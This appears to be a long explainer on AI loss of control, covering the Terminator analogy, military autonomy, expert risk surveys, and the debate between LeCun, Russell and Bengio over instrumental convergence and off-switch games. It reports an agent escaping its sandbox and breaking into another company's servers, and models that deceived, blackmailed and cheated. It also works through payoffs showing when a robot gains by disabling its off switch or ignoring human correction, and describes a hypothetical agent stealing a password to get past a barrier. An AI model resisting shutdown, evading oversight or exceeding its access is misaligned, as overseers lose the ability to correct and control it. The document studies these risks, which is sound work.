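# Will humans keep control of advanced AI? The arguments, the military question and the Terminator comparison

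## What losing control of AI means, and what the Terminator story says

Loss of control means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen. Some think it could end in human extinction, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Many people outside the field know the idea from *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film about a military computer network that turns on humanity. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had already raised the worry by the 1960s.

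This definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI that drew on more than 100 experts. It covers only cases in which no one controls the system and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If a criminal directs an AI against a bank, that is misuse, because someone still controls the AI. If an AI goes wrong and its owner shuts it down the next day, that is an ordinary malfunction.

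An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction in between. A chatbot will draft a complaint to a shop, while an agent may look up the order, fill in the shop's form and send it before its user sees the result. That leaves people less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system is disposed to pursue and what its makers or users intend. It can arise because developers train modern AI models on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a model may learn something other than what they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This kind of failure requires neither rebellion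 nor consciousness. In this literature, "goal" describes a pattern in what a system does.

A superintelligence would be an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Present systems surpass people in some fields and fall short in others, so none qualifies. The definition of loss of control does not require a superintelligence. People could become so dependent on ordinary systems that they could no longer take them out of service.

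Bengio and colleagues conclude that present systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control. An AI would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block people's countermeasures, all at once and in the real world. In laboratories, models had shown crude versions of some of these abilities, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. This judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025, and part of it is now out of date. Agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour; a year later they often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Kellman and Bahr reported in *James Cameron tried to warn us* (2026) that an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of another AI company. Neither fact shows that an AI could withstand people determined to stop it, which is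 the harder part of the definition to meet.

### The plot of the films

The 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, tells most of the back story. A company called Cyberdyne Systems supplies the American armed forces with computers so good that bombers fly without crews and never fail. Congress then funds Skynet, a network that takes over strategic defence decisions from people. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and learns faster and faster. In the small hours of 29 August it becomes self-aware. Its alarmed operators try to switch it off, and it fires nuclear missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterstrike will destroy its enemies at home. Three billion people die. The survivors fight the machines, and Skynet sends killers in human shape back through time to get rid of the resistance before it can form. Most of the film follows this attempt.

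The story has no hostile machine until 29 August. Before then, because a computer's record is excellent, people lawfully give it a decision that used to be theirs. The story therefore has two parts, a handover by people and a revolt by a machine, and dismissing the revolt as absurd doesn't address the handover.

Researchers use "loss of control" both for AI systems actively undermining human control and for people passively ceding it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both kinds. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction, but their chapter on loss of control, including its judgement about present systems, deals with the active kind. They describe the passive kind as a result of over-reliance, in which so many decisions and important functions depend on AI that human control erodes. A related term, gradual disempowerment, refers to a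 slow loss of human influence as people hand more decisions to AI, without any machine revolt. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

People who dismiss the risk of losing control of AI mostly attack the idea of a machine revolt, objecting that computers do not wake up or hate anyone. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology complains that policy circles often treat the whole subject as close to science fiction. Its analysts think loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. If they are right, the least dramatic part of the film is the most relevant to the real risk.

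### What "it will not happen" asserts

People who say that AI will never escape human control may mean several things, and one can be true while another is false.

One argument that humans will keep control of AI is that it will not want power, because ambition and the urge to dominate are traits of evolved animals that software has no reason to share. Another is that people could stop a dangerous system, because they would notice it and would still control the power supply. A third is that armed forces will never hand command to a machine, because doing so would be illegal and would go against their professional pride and self-interest.

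These claims correspond to the conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for active loss of control. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do damage. Since all three conditions have to hold, a sceptic about the revolt needs only one of the three claims to be true, provided it is reliably true of every system that matters. The handover is much harder to rule out, because a machine with no ambition can still end up making the decisions if people keep giving them to it, and a working off switch is of little use if nobody dares to use it. A sceptic about the handover therefore has to rely almost entirely on the claim that people will keep command, or on its civilian equivalent.

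People who say "Stop talking about Terminators" often mean that such talk does harm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who say that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention, research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This claim is about the effects of the talk and could be true or false whether or not the danger is real, so evidence about what machines can do will not settle it.

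### A gun on a warship

Whether people have handed over a decision depends on what they still do. Military writers classify this by where the human stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of spotting a target, deciding and firing. For example, a gun on a warship may be able to detect incoming missiles by radar, aim and shoot.

With a human in the loop, a ship's gun tracks a missile but waits for a sailor to approve the shot. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while the sailor watches a screen and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires without any human involvement. The crew can choose any of these settings on the same gun. Either of the last two makes it an autonomous weapon, which means that once switched on, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. If a missile will arrive in a few seconds, the sailor has so little time to intervene that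 being on the loop is close to being out of it.

The term "loop" describes how closely a person supervises an action, but not how large a decision the machine is making. Arguments about armed forces often confuse the two.

A decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions to a person who decides. Kellman and Bahr describe Lavender, Israeli software that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants; the Israeli military says that its analysts examine the suggested targets independently. The ship's gun on its automatic setting chooses targets itself, but within limits that people have set on the area of sky, the period of the watch, and the speed and size of the objects. A commander sets those limits and decides whether the ship fights at all, against whom and at what risk. Command authority is the recognised right to give such orders, together with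 responsibility for the result. A captain who switches the gun to automatic gives away the choice of targets but keeps command, whereas in the film Skynet receives command.

Delegation, letting a machine make a decision that a person would otherwise make, can also happen without anyone ordering it. If an officer formally approves every recommendation but reads none of them, the machine that was meant to advise is in effect deciding. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised concerns about an extreme case he called "the Terminator conundrum", in which machines can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules.

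### What experts expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about losing control of AI in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The journal article appeared in October 2025, but the 2,778 respondents answered in October 2023, a long time ago in this field. Each respondent got one of three wordings at random. For one wording, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. For another, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

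Those answers cannot both be right, because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. The gap is smaller than it looks, since 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave a figure of about 10% or more. People answer in round numbers, so a small shift moves the median from 5% to 10%, which also shows how coarse the estimates are. Some results from the same survey favour the sceptics. Of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent rated below an even chance, and 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

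Newer surveys have asked experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, it was 1% even with rapid progress. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the next five years. Their average probability of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5% if no further safeguards are introduced. Most of the difference is probably due to how the studies define catastrophe. In the second study, $100 billion in losses was enough, and the dangerous capabilities category includes misuse and accidents as well as misaligned systems.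 Neither study measures loss of control as such, and an AI could permanently escape control without killing anyone.

Individual estimates differ far more than medians do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several people's guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe, known as "p(doom)". The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, Elon Musk around 20%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these estimates refer to extinction, and others may include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

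These estimates can't be checked against a record of past cases, so nobody can tell whether people who say 10% are right one time in ten. The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at a Harvard event, asked nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers, gave a median between 40% and 60%. The form of the question matters too. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author recalls an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. She doubts that the effect would hold up widely, since she knows of only one time it has appeared.

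Only 15% of those invited to the 2023 survey took part, and a common suspicion is that worried researchers are more likely to respond. AI Impacts checked this by looking at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. That answers the suspicion fairly well, but it also shows that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise finds that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. The figures are good enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, but not to establish whether the right number is 1% or 30%.

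## The argument that AI has no drive to dominate

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for AI research with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made this argument in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Science fiction, they complain, has almost made it a law of nature that a clever enough computer will do whatever it must to survive, which probably includes ruling the human race. Zador and LeCun think this mistakes where motives come from. Their reasoning has four steps:

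1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals got their goals from natural selection. An instinct to survive helped their ancestors leave offspring, and among our own primate ancestors so did dominance over rivals.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.
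4. A capable AI would therefore have no wish to take over the world.

Zador and LeCun suggest that humans might see less of a link between intelligence and dominance if they had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the males sometimes fight but the females don't. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

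They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and at worst they can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war. Even then, they write, "the robots will remain under our command", and people would have only themselves to blame.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He accuses people who predict an AI takeover of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. Despots and serial killers do exist, but he traces them to brain circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He finds it telling that so few prophets imagine AI developing along what he calls female lines, able to solve problems and with no desire to dominate anyone. In a later piece, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls it a fallacy to infer a will to power from intelligence,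 since the two merely happen to come together in humans. (He also thinks no advanced society would build a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all others, but that is a claim about engineers.)

In a 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then working on AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, argued that nobody could usefully work yet on stopping AI from turning evil. He compared it to combating overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years. He said that translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read and still translated worse than people, so human-level AI would need very different methods.

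Eleven years later, AI agents' programming abilities have made that evidence out of date. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply to Ng's comparison that doesn't depend on how soon advanced AI arrives. Nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

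### What LeCun and the company heads say now

LeCun remains unworried, and thinks recent incidents with rogue agents were "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Much of what he says now, though, is about AI's ability. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting text. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that these models are very limited and will not lead to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"*). A month later in Seoul, he said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress is too gradual for a superhuman system to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

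LeCun himself considers this reassurance temporary. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He still expects people to direct them, much as a professor directs doctoral students, and says "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools to help themselves as a society. That reason concerns what people intend, so his case that machines won't seek to dominate still depends on the evolutionary argument.

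In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that such predictions were "not grounded in science" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He was answering a claim about this decade, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a low figure for that period. But the difference between a low chance and zero matters when the stakes are this high, and Huang offered no argument about what AI systems will be disposed to do.

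Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares the industry's reassurances to what tobacco companies used to tell the public about cigarettes. LeCun told the Paris audience that companies issue warnings partly to appear ethical. Both suspicions may be fair, but they aren't evidence of whether the premises are true.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes the no-drive argument seriously but rejects it in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. According to Infinity Compliance's *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*, Amodei summarizes the opposing view as saying that companies train models to do what people ask, so a model is no more likely to turn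 murderous than a robot vacuum cleaner, because there is nowhere for the impulse to come from. He answers with cases in which AI systems have deceived, blackmailed and cheated. Those cases need examining one by one, but the argument also depends on how AI systems acquire their dispositions, and a good deal is known about that.

### The animals

Almost nobody disputes the first premise. Philosophers who fear AI also accept it as the orthogonality thesis, the idea that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. But the premise also supports the case against Zador and LeCun. If intelligence doesn't bring ambition, it doesn't bring kindness either, so a very capable system could pursue a harmful goal as ably as a good one.

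The elephants and orangutans support part of the second premise by showing that an intelligent animal need not be domineering. But they all have a survival instinct, so they are not examples of intelligence without one. In the film, Skynet attacks to preserve itself.

Orangutans also illustrate a danger that the Scientific American essay leaves out, which is that one species can endanger another without wanting to rule over it. All three orangutan species are critically endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests for timber and palm oil.

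### Training as a form of selection

The third premise is true in the sense that natural selection did not shape AI systems, but developers do their own selecting. LeCun describes one common method in his conversation with Manyika. A language model produces many answers, people rate them, and the system adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that good answers score higher and bad ones lower. If the answers are computer programs or mathematical proofs, a computer can rate them by running or checking them. After many rounds, the model retains whatever scored well.

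Like training, evolution preserves behaviour that works without anyone having specified it, but the two differ in what counts as working. An animal that dies before it can breed leaves no offspring, so natural selection favoured survival in every species. Training doesn't reward a language model merely for lasting. Its developers choose what to score, and they can penalise any behaviour they notice and dislike. This difference supports Zador and LeCun's argument, because the similarity between training and evolution is not enough reason to expect a survival instinct in AI.

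Natural selection and AI training can both produce dispositions that differ from what they select for. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and it gave people a taste for sugar and an interest in sex. People can now satisfy both without leaving more descendants, by drinking fizzy drinks and having sex with contraception. Similarly, the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot had learned to go to a place, when its makers wanted it to get the coin.

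Suppose a company trains an agent to book travel and scores it only on whether the booking goes through. On one attempt, the agent stops at a page that requires a password. On another, it finds a colleague's password in an old file and completes the booking, which earns a higher score. After enough rounds of training, the agent habitually gets around barriers, although nobody asked it to and it has no evolutionary history of competing for mates. A rater who saw the stolen password would mark the attempt down, so whether the agent learns this habit depends heavily on how much the raters see.

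Zador and LeCun conclude that because AI did not evolve, its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. This third premise goes wrong because developers do not set goals directly in today's models. They reward behaviour and hope that the model learns the right goal.

### Motives in human text

Before any rating begins, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. That text is full of ambition, fear of death and workplace scheming, and it includes a fair number of stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. A model that predicts the next line of a blackmail letter well must have learned something about how blackmailers operate. Zador, LeCun and Pinker were writing before such models became the main kind of AI, so they didn't consider how this training affects the argument.

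LeCun said in Seoul, as 박 quotes him, that outside mathematics and software, today's AI replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated. If so, it could also have picked up what people want. That possibility somewhat weakens Pinker's complaint that people project human psychology onto AI, because developers trained it on material that reflects human psychology.

A model can imitate a motive without acting on it, as when it continues one of Macbeth's speeches. The text it learned from also contains plenty of people who do not try to dominate others, such as nurses, referees and politicians who accept losing an election. Developers then train the model towards one kind of character, usually a helpful one. In Seoul, LeCun was confident that developers can stop language models from giving dangerous answers by fine-tuning them, which means training them further. He was less confident with Manyika,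 saying that fine-tuning covers the common questions but always misses a long tail of others, on which a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. He was talking about knowledge, but the same problem probably applies to good conduct.

So the impulses do have a possible source. Experiments are needed to find out how often they show up in behaviour, since reasoning about evolution can't settle that either way.

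### A system that people have given a goal

Zador and LeCun accept that AI will have goals, because people will set them. LeCun told Forlini that the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test such systems. If he is right, the agents broke into another company's computers while following instructions, and having no drive to dominate did not prevent it. If he is wrong, the agents had dispositions that nobody asked for, which is worse for his argument. Better sandboxes may well be the remedy, but that is an argument for competent engineering and doesn't depend on how primates evolved. The instrumental convergence thesis extends the worry to very different goals, since staying switched on and having more resources help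 with most of them.

LeCun has a design for machines with goals, which he calls objective-driven AI. In a LinkedIn post of August 2025, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he proposed to "hardwire" AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The central part is a world model *f*, which takes the present state of the world *s* and a possible action *a* and predicts the next state, *f*(*s*, *a*). The system can use the model to test sequences of actions, discard those that break a guardrail, and carry out the remaining one that comes closest to the objective.

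Some of the guardrails are simple, such as "Don't run people over", an example from The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The two most important are submission to humans and empathy. LeCun regards them all as the machine's equivalent of instincts. He thinks the design also needs agents that can predict the outcome of their actions. In an April 2026 lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no present agents can do this and that this "might be dangerous".

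Engineers could read the objective in this design, which they can't do with a language model, and a cunning request couldn't get the system to skip a rule that every plan has to pass. Writing the rules is the hard part. A car can measure its distance from a pedestrian, but nobody has a comparable measure of empathy, and "submission to humans" doesn't specify which humans, or what happens when they disagree. A planner that searches thousands of options for the best score is also good at finding harmful options that the rules don't forbid. And it can respect a guardrail only as far as it correctly predicts the results of its actions. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, and that work may show how serious these problems are, but the design is still at the research stage.

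Fortune (2025) reports that Hinton expects AI to eventually become power-hungry enough to threaten people. He doubts that anyone can keep it permanently submissive, and wants developers to give it something like a mother's care for her child. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. The two disagree about how great the danger is, but both now want developers to build protective drives into AI. LeCun is therefore promising much more than he did in 2019, when he argued mostly from what machines lack, because his case now depends on engineers succeeding in building those drives.

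The original argument is right that greater intelligence alone is no reason to expect ambition, and Pinker is right to mock forecasts that AI will crave power because clever humans do. But it doesn't follow that robots will stay under our command. People can lose control of a machine that has no ambitions, as a driver does when a lorry's brakes fail on a hill.

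## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to keep power

A machine with no ambition may still do its job better if nobody can switch it off. This is the main reply to Zador and LeCun, and it is compatible with nearly everything they say about animals and evolution. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so any reliable plan for fetching it has to keep the robot running.

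The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued this in 2008. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarizes his point that even a robot that doesn't care whether it lives or dies must avoid death if death would prevent it from achieving its goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal, such as earning money, matters only because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom listed five that would help with a very wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A system whose only goal was to calculate digits of π could use all five. For example, it could calculate more digits with more computers, and fewer if people reprogrammed it to do something else.

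Bostrom says that these things would help almost any agent, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Few critics object to the first claim, and most of the dispute is about the inference.

### When it pays to disable the switch

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing its task and nothing otherwise, and there is a chance *p* that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, and doing so reduces its reward by *c*, its expected reward is 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch gives the higher expected reward whenever *c* is less than *p*. With a 5% chance of being switched off, the robot does better by disabling the switch if this reduces its reward by less than 0.05, whether its task is to make coffee or to cure cancer.

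The result depends on the reward covering only the task. If the makers subtract 100 for tampering with the switch, the robot does better to leave it alone. The robot also has to account for the risk of getting caught. If people notice the tampering with probability *q* and then shut the robot down for good, tampering yields 1 − *q*, which is better than obeying only if *q* is less than *p*. A weak robot under close watch faces a large *q* and does better to obey, but *q* is close to zero for a robot that could outwit or overpower everyone around it.

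Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from a more general analysis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may be of little use for prediction, because we often can't tell which options give an agent more power unless we know its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

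### The 2019 exchange

After Scientific American published Zador and LeCun's essay in September 2019, LeCun posted it on Facebook, and Russell, Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text. Russell described a toy problem in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" and said the agent needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to act this way.

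LeCun replied that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends once it has delivered the coffee. He added that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new ones later. It was like saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but why would anyone leave out the brakes? (He also thought that people could physically attack a rogue machine or build a second one to defeat it, but those are claims about stopping it.)

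LeCun's first point is correct for fetching coffee, but a machine could still harm someone who got in its way before it finished, and many jobs, such as running a power grid, never finish. On the second point, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell used this example against him, arguing that Facebook's platform was very powerful, though not especially clever, and that its makers had given it the wrong objective. LeCun thought the episode was unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

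By the end, LeCun was suggesting that they largely agreed: nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they differed over the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective people could not change. Instrumental convergence matters most to this risk, because a system pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from changing it.

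Zador questioned whether killing people would be the robot's best solution, since they might retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough for retaliation not to be a threat could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Russell made the stronger argument, since such a robot would already be out of control.

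Bengio said the dispute came down to whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, and that Russell might not. LeCun's final argument was that no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained each one in advance, and it then carried out its task without reference to the objective. He wrote that until someone had a design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". AI agents now devise strategies on real computer systems, which weakens his argument. His remark about training still matters, because a trained model does not necessarily pursue the reward used to train it.

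### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell blames the danger on the usual way of designing AI, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective that it treats as known. He would rather build machines that are uncertain what their objective is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind this approach: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

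Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. A robot is considering an act but doesn't know how much the act is worth to a particular person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

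| Robot's choice | If the act is good (0.6) | If the act is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the person blocks the act whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the act would be good or bad. Such a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, because it learns something about its own objective when the person presses the switch.

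But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the act is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot does better to ignore anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. In this version of the game, it defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. The worry is that a far more capable AI might treat adults the same way.

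*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that making the robot too uncertain causes it to ask for permission so often that it is hardly useful.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) gives further reasons why a robot might not defer. One is that it might mishear the answer to its question. In his example, a robot assistant thinks that a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, so a 2% chance of mistaking her yes for a no, or the reverse, would make asking the worse choice. Neth also points out that a robot might not value information at all, for example if its designers make it give extra weight to the worst case.

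A robot may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but only the user knows which version she has. New code crashes an old system, while old code on a new system merely fails. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average result is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average is 1.75. Skipping the question benefits the user here, but the original guarantee no longer holds for an AI that knows more than its overseers, which is the kind people worry about. Giving the human more information is not a safe remedy, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which it makes the AI defer less.

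All these games assume a robot whose objective is the person's good, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. For agents in general, *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

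The coffee robot is a single example, so it can't show that most goals give an agent a reason to keep power. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove that they do in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step between a finite number of states. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward in total.

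They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

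Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run, so only where they end up matters. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in the kitchen or in the hall. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to those outcomes in six ways, and being switched off gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With 99 other places to end up, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this and applied it to Pac-Man, where the optimal policy avoids immediate death under most reward functions, including ones quite unlike the game's own scoring.

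The theorem is sound, but it doesn't directly describe a trained model. It covers only finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and only optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have in complicated settings. "Most" gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, but developers usually try to choose good rewards, as the paper acknowledges. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

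The theorem also treats the reward function as the agent's goal. According to a footnote to an updated text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, this is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and untrue in others. For a language model, reward is mainly a signal that adjusts the parameters during training. Turner has since warned that this line of work gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. He and Prasad Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which covers a range of decision-making procedures, but the results still concern tendencies across many possible targets.

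The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the way the theorem counts states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the problem has an easy fix, or the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent will do.

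### From useful to likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes Bostrom's inference. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to the shop and develop advanced technology.

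Gallow then grants Bostrom the generous assumption that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices the agent would tend to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires as they are, or open up more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. The biases he finds may be slight, because he counts one of *n* possible acts as favoured if its probability is above 1/*n*.

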